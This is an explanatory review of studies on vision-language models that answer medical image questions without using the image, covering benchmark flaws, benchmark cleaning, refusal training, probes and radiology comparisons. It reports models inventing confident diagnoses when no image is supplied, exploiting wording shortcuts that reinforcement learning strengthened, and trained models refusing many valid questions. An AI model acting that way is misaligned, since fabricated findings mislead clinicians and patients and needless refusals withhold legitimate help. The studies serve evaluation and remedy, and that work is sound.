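The Stanford team's second measure is the mirage score, a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them (877) correctly without the images and 65.5% with them, so its mirage score is about 0.67.

The mirage score doesn't account for lucky guesses, so it overstates the share of a model's ability that doesn't depend on images. A model that picked at random without the images would get 20% of these questions right. If it scored 65.5% with them, its mirage score would be 0.31, even though the wording hadn't helped it. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracy figures lowers its score from 0.67 to 0.52. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice law questions, recommends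 a similar correction based on each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions.

A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model failed to notice the missing image. In its multiple-choice tests, the team told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so the model wasn't allowed to point out the problem instead.

The team's own counts contradict its claim that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. The table covers the three models and three tests for which the team published counts. MicroVQA consists of questions about microscope images, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

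| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Gain from images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 0.71 |
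| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 | 0.47 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 0.55 |

The claim holds in seven of the nine cases but fails for Gemini-3-Pro on both medical and biological tests. On MedXpertQA-MM, it gained 39.9 points from the images, more than the 37.9% it scored without them. It was also the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, as one would hope from a model that makes better use of images.

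The counts may come from a different run than the team's headline results. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives a range of 60% to 99% for the headline mirage scores, but all three of Gemini-3-Pro's scores in the table are below 60%. Different prompts could explain this. The team found that Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate without images when the prompt named the test, so leaving out the name would lower its scores.

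### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The study included Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters that can't process images. The team trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On held-out ReXVQA questions, the model scored higher than human radiologists and every leading vision-language model the team compared it with.

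The model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Suppose "no fluid around the lungs" is correct 80% of the time it appears as an option. A model can learn this from the training questions, but a radiologist taking the test once can't. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand.

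The result is strong evidence that the test is flawed, and it does not show that the model can diagnose anyone. A hospital that chose software by its ReXVQA score could end up with a program that cannot examine a patient's X-ray. Keeping the held-out questions private did not prevent this problem, because they followed the same patterns as the public ones.

### Guessing openly

The Stanford team tested GPT-5.1 without images, both with and without telling the model that the image had been removed. When they told it, they also asked for a best guess with a reason.

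GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when the prompt included the warning and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if the warning made no difference.

The team infers that the model works in two modes. When told to guess, it relies on obvious clues in the question. When nothing indicates that the image is missing, it behaves as if it had one, which somehow lets it exploit subtler patterns. That is possible, but the added sentences might also have reduced accuracy in a simpler way, for example by leading the model to reason less about a question it was told to guess at. The team acknowledges that it hasn't identified the mechanism. Either way, a no-image test in which the model is told the image is missing can underestimate how many questions it can answer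 without one.

### B-Clean

The team proposes a method called B-Clean for repairing existing tests. Researchers first give the questions, without the images, to every model they want to compare. They delete every question that any model answered correctly, then run the models with images on the rest. They can also train a text-only model to find more questions with telltale patterns, but the team skipped this step in its own trial.

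| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean deleted about three-quarters of each test, but many of those questions may have been good. If three models guess independently on a five-option question, there is a 49% chance that at least one is right, so B-Clean would delete about half of a flawless test. With four options, as in the version of MMMU-Pro that the team used, it would delete 58%. Adding models makes this worse, since ten independent guessers would leave only 11% of a five-option test.

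B-Clean leaves harder questions in the test, which would not happen if it removed only lucky guesses. GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA show this. With images, it answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly, including 37 of the 240 that B-Clean kept (15%). The other 604 correct answers were on deleted questions. Even if these included all 456 questions that it had answered correctly without images, it must have answered at least 148 of the remaining 346 deleted questions correctly (43%).

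Without images, GPT-5.1 had failed on both those 346 questions and the 240 survivors. With images, it got at least 43% of the first group right but only 15% of the second. B-Clean removed the first group only because a Gemini model had answered those questions without images. The survivors are evidently harder for GPT-5.1 even when it has the images, so the drop from 61.5% to 15.4% greatly overstates how much of its original score it got without using the images.

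A score of 15.4% is also below the 20% expected from random guessing. Part of the shortfall may be bad luck, since a random guesser would score this low about one time in 20. But B-Clean can also push scores below 20%. It deletes all the questions on which a model's earlier answer was right, so a model that ignores the image and repeats that answer will get every remaining question wrong. Questions with mistakes in the answer key also tend to remain. If 3% of MicroVQA's answers were wrong and all of those questions remained, they would make up 13% of the cleaned test.

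The Stanford team warns that the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* shows why a newer model can't simply be added later. In that study, researchers filtered law questions until the model Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without seeing the questions.

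A less drastic filter would keep more good questions. *MMGist* (2026) tests five models without images and drops a question with more than two options only if their average accuracy on it exceeds 50%. If each model answers once, such a question is dropped when at least three are right, which would happen by luck on about 6% of five-option questions. The limit for yes-or-no questions is 80%. Overall, the filter removed 40.7% of the original pool.

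Researchers can also write questions whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test outside medicine, GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 problems without the image. People averaged 96.1% with the images, but the best model solved 9 problems, so the test is too hard to distinguish well between today's models.

### Do the models use images at all?

Some readers took the Stanford study to mean that vision-language models don't really process images. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study "damning" and argued that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The blog post *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* replies that the results show weaknesses in the tests and don't measure the models' ability to see.

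The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro supports the blog's reading. None of the three models answered any of its 428 questions correctly without images, but with images they answered 67% to 73% correctly. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would have scored zero. The Stanford team says it does not claim that models never use images. On MicroVQA, however, the three models scored close to chance after cleaning, so success on diagrams and textbook figures is weak evidence that they can read microscope slides.

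### Why training doesn't prevent mirages

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. During training, the model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct answer) and falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to correct answers.

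Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. A model that makes the best possible use of both the question and the image reaches a loss of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

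The term on the right, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the answer beyond what the question already reveals. If it is close to zero, the two models have nearly the same loss, and developers can't tell from the loss which one they have.

Suppose a model learns to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays that always show whether the lung has collapsed, so a model that reads them perfectly can reach a loss of zero. If half the lungs are collapsed, a model that ignores the X-rays can get no lower than 1 bit per question, but if 95% of the answers are "no", it can reach 0.29 bits. Learning to read the X-rays perfectly therefore lowers the loss less than a third as much in the second case, although missing a collapsed lung is just as harmful.

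Having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of images that Ahmed and colleagues studied. Their formula explains much more about questions where this gain was small than about those where it was large.

A second part of Ahmed and colleagues' explanation applies to every kind of question. Ordinary training examples always include the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does without one. They suggest that when the image is missing, the model answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect and publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why invented diagnoses tend to be of serious disease. This fits the Stanford results, but it depends on an assumption about how models answer without an image.

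### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language to match each question with its own image instead of four wrong ones. The second trains the model on each question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image of a completely different kind. The model is trained to give the usual answer when it has the correct image and to refuse in the other three cases.

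The researchers trained ten open models with TIDE, some of them more than once, which gave 15 trained versions. Each version was tested on 1,000 new questions with the same four types of image. The models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the black and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied | Error counted | Before | After |
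|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

TIDE almost eliminated mirages for black images but helped much less when the model received the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The model also refused far more often when nothing was wrong, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. In one version of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 3%, but the model refused 44% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

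Needless refusals matter because missing images are rare. If a clinic sent Qwen2.5-VL-7B 10,000 questions, ten of them with a black image, TIDE would prevent about seven mirages but cause about 1,220 extra refusals, at the rates in the table. A program that checks for black images could prevent the same seven with almost no refusals. TIDE is more useful for problems that a simple program can't detect, but it works least well on one of these, a wrong image of the right kind. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and needless refusals after training. In one run, making refusals less likely cut needless ones from 29% to 10%, and the resulting mirage rate was 10%.

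The researchers varied the training examples to see how they affected the mirage rate. Ordinary extra training, using only questions with correct images, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45% to 96%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77%. The rate fell to 6% only when the examples included both black and wrong images. It made no clear difference whether the researchers chose the wrong images carefully or at random.

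These results support the idea that models need to practise on missing and wrong images, but they are weaker support for the formula. The first stage, which the formula inspired, raised the mirage rate when used alone without a filter. The mathematical proof also applies to a slightly different training method, which left the rate almost unchanged when the researchers tried it. Most of the improvement seems to come from the second stage.

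GPT-5.5 judged the responses and labeled more of them mirages than human reviewers did, so the true rates are probably lower. TIDE also cut mirages from 38% to 5% on MMStar, a separate public test, without reducing accuracy.

Other remedies don't change the model. A separate program can check whether the image matches the question and block the answer if it doesn't. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best such filters reduced mirages about as much as TIDE, but the model gave fewer correct answers. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was missing also worked, but it then refused to answer 38% of valid questions.

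In a companion study on heart scans, the Stanford team used software that compared a model's answers with and without the image, among other checks, and treated answers that barely changed as suspect. The mirage rate fell to zero and diagnostic accuracy did not drop. However, if a patient's heart is healthy and the model's default answer is "healthy", the two answers will match and be treated as suspect even when the model has used the scan properly.

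### Looking for mirages inside a model

A model may also ignore an image it is given, and its answer won't reveal this. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally while processing the question and answer. It used probes, which are simple programs that learn to predict something from those numbers.

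The researchers asked two open models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the answer given without the image and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected that the image was missing. They also looked for cases where slightly rewording the question changed the label. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels, so a probe trained on these pairs can't rely on the topic to tell them apart.

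The simplest probes identified the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for random guessing. A program that used only the words of the answers scored 45% to 67%, so the activations contain some extra information. But the probes' advantage was sometimes tiny. On MedXpertQA, one model's probe scored 68.0% and the word-based program scored 66.7%.

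Probes that used the change in activations when the image was added did much better, at 71% to 97%. However, these probes had an advantage because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing answers with and without the image. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that reads a healthy X-ray correctly is labelled "mirage-like" if it would have guessed "healthy" without the image.

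Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. The model either picks the most likely answer from the question's wording or forms something like an internal picture of the missing image and answers from that. They base this partly on differences between tests. In VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images, 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with about half in MedXpertQA. The wording of VQA-RAD questions also made the correct answer less likely on average than a bare "What is the answer?" did, so the wording alone does not easily explain the mirages.

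If they are right, rewriting test questions to remove clues would reduce only the first kind. They present the idea as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. A stronger test would alter the activations that supposedly carry the internal picture and see whether the mirage disappears.

### Newer and larger models

It is unclear whether mirages become more common as models improve. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* predicts that they will, because a model with more knowledge can answer more questions from the text. It cites mirage rates of 43% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for the newer GPT-5.1. But Ahmed and colleagues found that mirage rates fell with model size in Qwen2.5-VL, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. More knowledge may well raise accuracy without images, but training probably has more effect on whether a model points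 out that the image is missing.

Recent models differ widely in how they respond to a missing image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) asked several models whether X-rays showed particular findings, but withheld the X-rays. Gemma-4-26B declined every question, as a doctor would want. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of the correct answers it had given with the X-rays, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86%, almost entirely by answering "no". Of these three models, the largest was the least affected by losing the X-rays.

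The latest commercial models also show some progress. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine of them, including a version of Gemini 4, and none reported the finding in question on a blank image. However, a model that handles a blank image correctly may behave differently when no image is supplied.

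## Medical questions answered with the image in view

A vision-language model that receives the image may still answer from the wording of the question alone. Researchers test for this by asking the model to mark the relevant part of the image, or by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Boxes around organs

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can locate organs. The researchers wrote 418 requests, such as "Locate the liver", for images from SLAKE, a public set of radiology questions that comes with correct boxes around the organs. Each model replied with the coordinates of a box. The researchers scored it by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. The score runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

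Suppose the correct box around a tumour measures 4 cm by 4 cm. A box of the same size placed 1 cm too far to the right overlaps it by 12 square centimetres, and together they cover 20, so the score is 12/20, or 0.6. If the box is 2 cm too far to the right, the score drops to 8/24, or 0.33. A box around the whole lung, measuring 12 cm by 20 cm, contains the entire tumour but scores only 16/240, or 0.07.

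| Model | Average overlap | Boxes scoring at least 0.5 | Wrong side, out of 56 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 42 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 4.3% | 41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 3 |
| Same central box every time | 0.10 | 2.6% | |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the fixed central box, though its boxes were still usually poor. Chen and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they describe all the models as at or barely above the fixed box's level. Two models built for medicine, Lingshu and MedGemma, did worse than the fixed box. Small targets were the hardest for most models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 on the smallest quarter, partly because models tended to draw a box around a whole organ when the target was a small lesion inside it.

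The last column covers requests that named a side, such as "left kidney". A model that picked sides at random would be wrong about 28 times out of 56, so GPT-5.1's 42 errors suggest it followed a mistaken rule. Scans usually show the patient as if facing the viewer, with the left kidney on the right of the picture, and GPT-5.1 may have taken "left" to mean the left of the picture. A doctor who relied on such a box could drain fluid from the wrong side of a patient's chest. Stating the convention in the request might prevent this error.

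Inaccurate bounding boxes are only weak evidence that a model does not use the image. A model could recognise an enlarged heart but be unable to give its coordinates, and GPT-5.5 answered 80% of SLAKE's yes-or-no and one-word questions correctly.

Locating findings also remains difficult for models that operate radiology software. *ABRA* (2026) tested ten of them on marking findings in scans. The models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 out of 1 when the researchers supplied the findings, but no higher than 0.25 when the models had to find them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. The models could use the software, so most of the difficulty was in reading the scans.

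### Answering from a cropped image

Chen and colleagues tested whether models answer more accurately when they cannot rely on the wrong part of a scan. They cropped the image for each of 589 SLAKE questions about organs and abnormalities to the correct box. Accuracy on yes-or-no and one-word questions fell for all four models.

| Model | Full image | Cropped to the correct box |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
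| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

The likely reason is that cropping removes context. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, a radiologist compares its width with that of the chest, and a box around the heart cuts off most of the chest. But cropped images also differ from the images that models usually receive, which could reduce accuracy by itself. Comparing the correct crop with a random crop of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

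Models also did worse when they had to find the region and then answer from their own crop. On all of SLAKE's yes-or-no and one-word questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5.1 gained about one point on these questions but did worse on those needing longer answers.

The results reverse the finding in the paper's April 2026 version that correct boxes helped. Chen and colleagues also disclose that an earlier run had counted empty responses as answers, and that a software fault had discarded up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes. The current results come from corrected runs, but they cover only four models and one dataset, and the program that marked the answers has not been checked against human markers. The results show that cropping is a poor remedy, but not that models already rely on the right part of the full image.

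Training can improve a model's answers while removing its ability to point to its evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions and answers alone, which raised its accuracy on SLAKE's yes-or-no and one-word questions from 64.6% to 77.1%. When asked to mark its evidence with a box, the model then produced no usable boxes in 418 attempts, a failure that checking only the answers would have missed. Adding examples with randomly assigned boxes made it produce boxes again, but in the wrong places. When examples with correct boxes made up about 15% of the training set, the model's overlap score rose to 0.36 on new images and it kept the gain in accuracy.

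### Five versions of the same question

A counterfactual image test doesn't require the model to draw anything. Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, asked each question with several versions of the image:

- the real image
- a blank grey image
- a shuffled image, cut into small squares and rearranged, which keeps the textures but destroys the anatomy
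- no image at all
- a similar but wrong image, meant to look like the original but have a different correct answer.

If the question is whether a lung has collapsed and the real X-ray shows that it has, a good wrong image would be a similar X-ray of a healthy lung. The researchers also tried adding noise or blur to the real image.

The table shows accuracy on 400 questions from four public medical tests. All four models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two were trained further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, in this case correct answers. CORAL is the researchers' own version.

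| Model | Real | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on images and text | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The original model scored 56.5% with real images and about 44% with shuffled ones. The difference of about 13 points is the visual part of its score. The remaining 44 or so points are the shortcut part, which includes lucky guesses as well as answers the model worked out from the wording.

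The size of the visual part depends on which score the researchers subtract. With the no-image score, the visual part is 22 points for the original model and 12.5 for CORAL, so CORAL seems to depend less on images. With the shuffled-image score, it is 13 points for the original model and 16.5 for CORAL, so CORAL seems to depend more on images. The original model may score poorly without an image partly because it declines to answer, which would make the no-image comparison misleading.

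A difference in average accuracy also hides changes in opposite directions. The original model answered 26.8% of the questions correctly only with the real image and 14% correctly only with the shuffled one, a net gain of about 13 points from the real image.

### What CORAL gained

CORAL's training gives one point for a correct answer and another half point if the answer changes when a similar but wrong image replaces the real one. A model that always answers "no" earns the full point when "no" is correct, but never the extra half. One loophole is that a wrong answer also earns half a point if it changes.

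Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The largest gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, which also supplied some of CORAL's training examples. Zafar and colleagues didn't compare CORAL with a model trained on the same examples without the extra half point, so training on similar questions may account for some or all of the improvement.

The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. Zafar and colleagues count this as a reduction in visual hallucination. But a model can also lower this share by giving the same answer whichever image it is shown, and one that ignored every image would score zero. CORAL gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 70% of the time, up from 52% for the original model. The researchers acknowledge that this rise counts against their method.

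The choice of similar images may be part of the problem. The training software looked for the most similar image with a different recorded answer, but that answer might be to a different question. Two nearly identical liver scans could have the recorded answers "liver" and "yes" because one question asked which organ was shown and the other asked whether it was healthy. The model would then earn the extra half point for changing a correct answer.

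### Better scores and weaker grounding

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers rewards a model equally whether it uses the image or a clue in the wording. In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist, members of an open research community run by Cohere Labs, reported that this training had raised accuracy while weakening visual grounding. They studied the original model and the two reinforcement-learning versions in the table above. In the version trained on images and text, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the share of answers that changed when the image was shuffled fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

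The gain in accuracy is nine questions out of 400, which was not statistically significant according to the later paper. There is stronger evidence that the model's grounding weakened. It kept its answer on about 34 more questions than the original model did, and its accuracy without an image rose by 20 points, although some of that rise may come from learning to always give an answer.

The two papers report the same results for shuffled images but describe the shuffling differently. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the model received another randomly chosen image from the same test, whereas the later paper describes rearranged squares of the original. If the model received another patient's scan, an unchanged answer may well have been correct, because both patients could have healthy livers. Zafar and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the model's answers did not depend on the image at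 all, but the true share could be much lower.

On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, the model trained only on text scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. This difference is probably too uncertain to rely on. With 100 questions, its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* illustrates the danger with an example in which models were asked "Is the liver normal?" and shown a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The model trained only on text responded that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for assessing the liver, but still described the liver as normal. The model trained on images and text declined to answer. One might expect the opposite from the averages, since the model trained on images and text changed its answers less often overall.

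### Swapping patients

When a model gives the same answer after its image is replaced, the result is easier to interpret if researchers know whether the answer should have changed. The chest X-ray study that withheld images from several models, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, also replaced each X-ray with two from other patients. The correct answer was the same as before for one of them and the opposite for the other.

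Suppose the question is whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the model correctly answers "yes". The answer should stay "yes" if the new patient also has fluid and change to "no" otherwise. The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly with the original X-ray.

| Model | Kept its answer when it should | Changed its answer when it should |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
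| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer changed. The other three models changed their answers far more often when the correct answer changed, which shows they used the images, but they were still wrong about half the time in those cases.

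The model may have made some of those errors by misreading the new X-ray rather than ignoring it. However, a model that misread X-rays at random would be equally accurate on both replacements. Gemma-4-26B was 24 points more accurate when its old answer was still correct, which suggests that the question was biasing it towards that answer.

In the same study, a language model that received no images answered 55.3% of all 2,548 questions correctly, more than either Mistral-Small-4-119B or LLaVA-Med-7B. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B. On questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B scored about 10 points higher than the language model on a measure that gives equal weight to patients with and without the finding.

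Users couldn't tell from the models' confidence which answers came from the image. Confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding.

### When the patient's history is enough

Doctors also use a patient's history and the prevalence of a disease, so it isn't necessarily a flaw when a model does. This argument is strongest for exam questions, which often describe the patient in detail.

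In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from the Italian state medical exam that they judged to require an image. They asked four models each question ten times with the real image and with a blank one.

| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
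| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Sixty questions are too few to rank most of the models. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so Gemini's drop equals about one and a half questions. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of randomness in each model's answers but doesn't show how the model would do on different questions.

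GPT-4o's score drops much more with blank images, but Felizzi and colleagues attribute its low score largely to refusals, which are weak evidence of how much the model relies on a real image. GPT-4o still answered some questions from the text alone. One question described a 73-year-old man with a growing brown patch, including its size, texture and edges, and the model correctly identified the patch as a harmless skin growth.

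A larger study, *JMed48k* (2026), tests 21 models on 2,579 questions from Japanese professional licensing exams, with and without the images. It records separately which questions each model gets right only with the image and which it gets right only without it, so gains and losses don't cancel out.

Whether an answer should change depends on how much the history has already established. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and wrongly suggests it in 10% of those who don't. If the history makes pneumonia 90% likely, a clear X-ray lowers the probability to

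(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 67%.

Pneumonia is still the best answer. If the history makes it only 50% likely, the same X-ray lowers the probability to 18%, and the answer should change. In both cases the model's confidence in pneumonia should fall. A model that keeps its diagnosis and remains 90% confident has not used the X-ray properly.

A small drop in accuracy is therefore legitimate if the text alone supports most of the answers and the model still changes its answer when the image contradicts the text. Average accuracy can't show whether the second condition holds. If the image contradicts the history in only five of 100 questions, a model that ignores images loses just five percentage points of accuracy, but it is wrong about all five patients. Felizzi and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the image is replaced with one that shows a different disease.

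Patient history doesn't excuse the models in the chest X-ray study, because the questions named a finding and gave no history. The correct answer therefore depended on the X-ray.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would abstain by giving them a "none of the above" option when they rated breast X-rays for signs of cancer. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with an unrelated photograph, MedGemma never chose that option. Lingshu chose it for the photograph but not for a blank image.

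### Frontier models and radiologists

Tests against radiologists are more practical in that they measure whether a model can make the right diagnosis from a difficult scan. Unpublished cases are best for this because a model can't have memorised them during training.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases, including X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best of five AI models, GPT-5, 30%. The team kept the cases private and tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on them two months later. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that the newer model diagnosed 51% correctly through Google's web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface. It correctly identified an inflamed appendix that GPT-5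 had misdiagnosed as another bowel problem.

The second version of the test, published in 2026, covers 200 cases and 16 models. It also measures whether a model leaves a diagnosis to a person when it should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

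The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and almost matched the radiologists.

A simplified example shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a confident answer gains ten points if correct and loses ten if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model and a radiologist each confidently diagnose 110 of the 200 cases correctly. The model confidently gets the other 90 wrong and scores 200. The radiologist confidently gets 40 wrong, answers "I don't know" to 50, and scores 700.

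Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand over, so not all models have this weakness.

The rapid improvement is good evidence that leading models can use medical images, since hints in the wording are unlikely to explain so many correct diagnoses of difficult scans. But these cases are much harder than typical ones, so the scores don't show how often a model would be wrong in an ordinary clinic.

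A model can also use an image but stop examining it too soon. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, 28 of which remain private. Each case included a feature chosen to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality they found, a mistake that radiologists also make. For example, a model might correctly report a broken rib on an X-ray taken after a fall but miss the collapsed lung beside it.

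## Breast screening, draft radiology reports and the clinician's judgement

Radiologists and AI models both miss things on difficult scans, and hospitals hope that each will catch what the other misses. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more breast cancers while doing much less reading. But in experiments, wrong suggestions from AI have led radiologists to raise false alarms and miss cancers they might have found alone.

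### How the MASAI trial sorted mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each one, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the trial, in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. With more than 50,000 women in each group, random assignment makes the groups nearly identical in age and risk, so a clear difference in results almost certainly comes from how the radiologists read the scans. The women didn't know their group. The radiologists knew which group's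 scans they were reading, but they chose the group by rolling a die before each session.

The AI system, Transpara, is a specialised detector that gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Score | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
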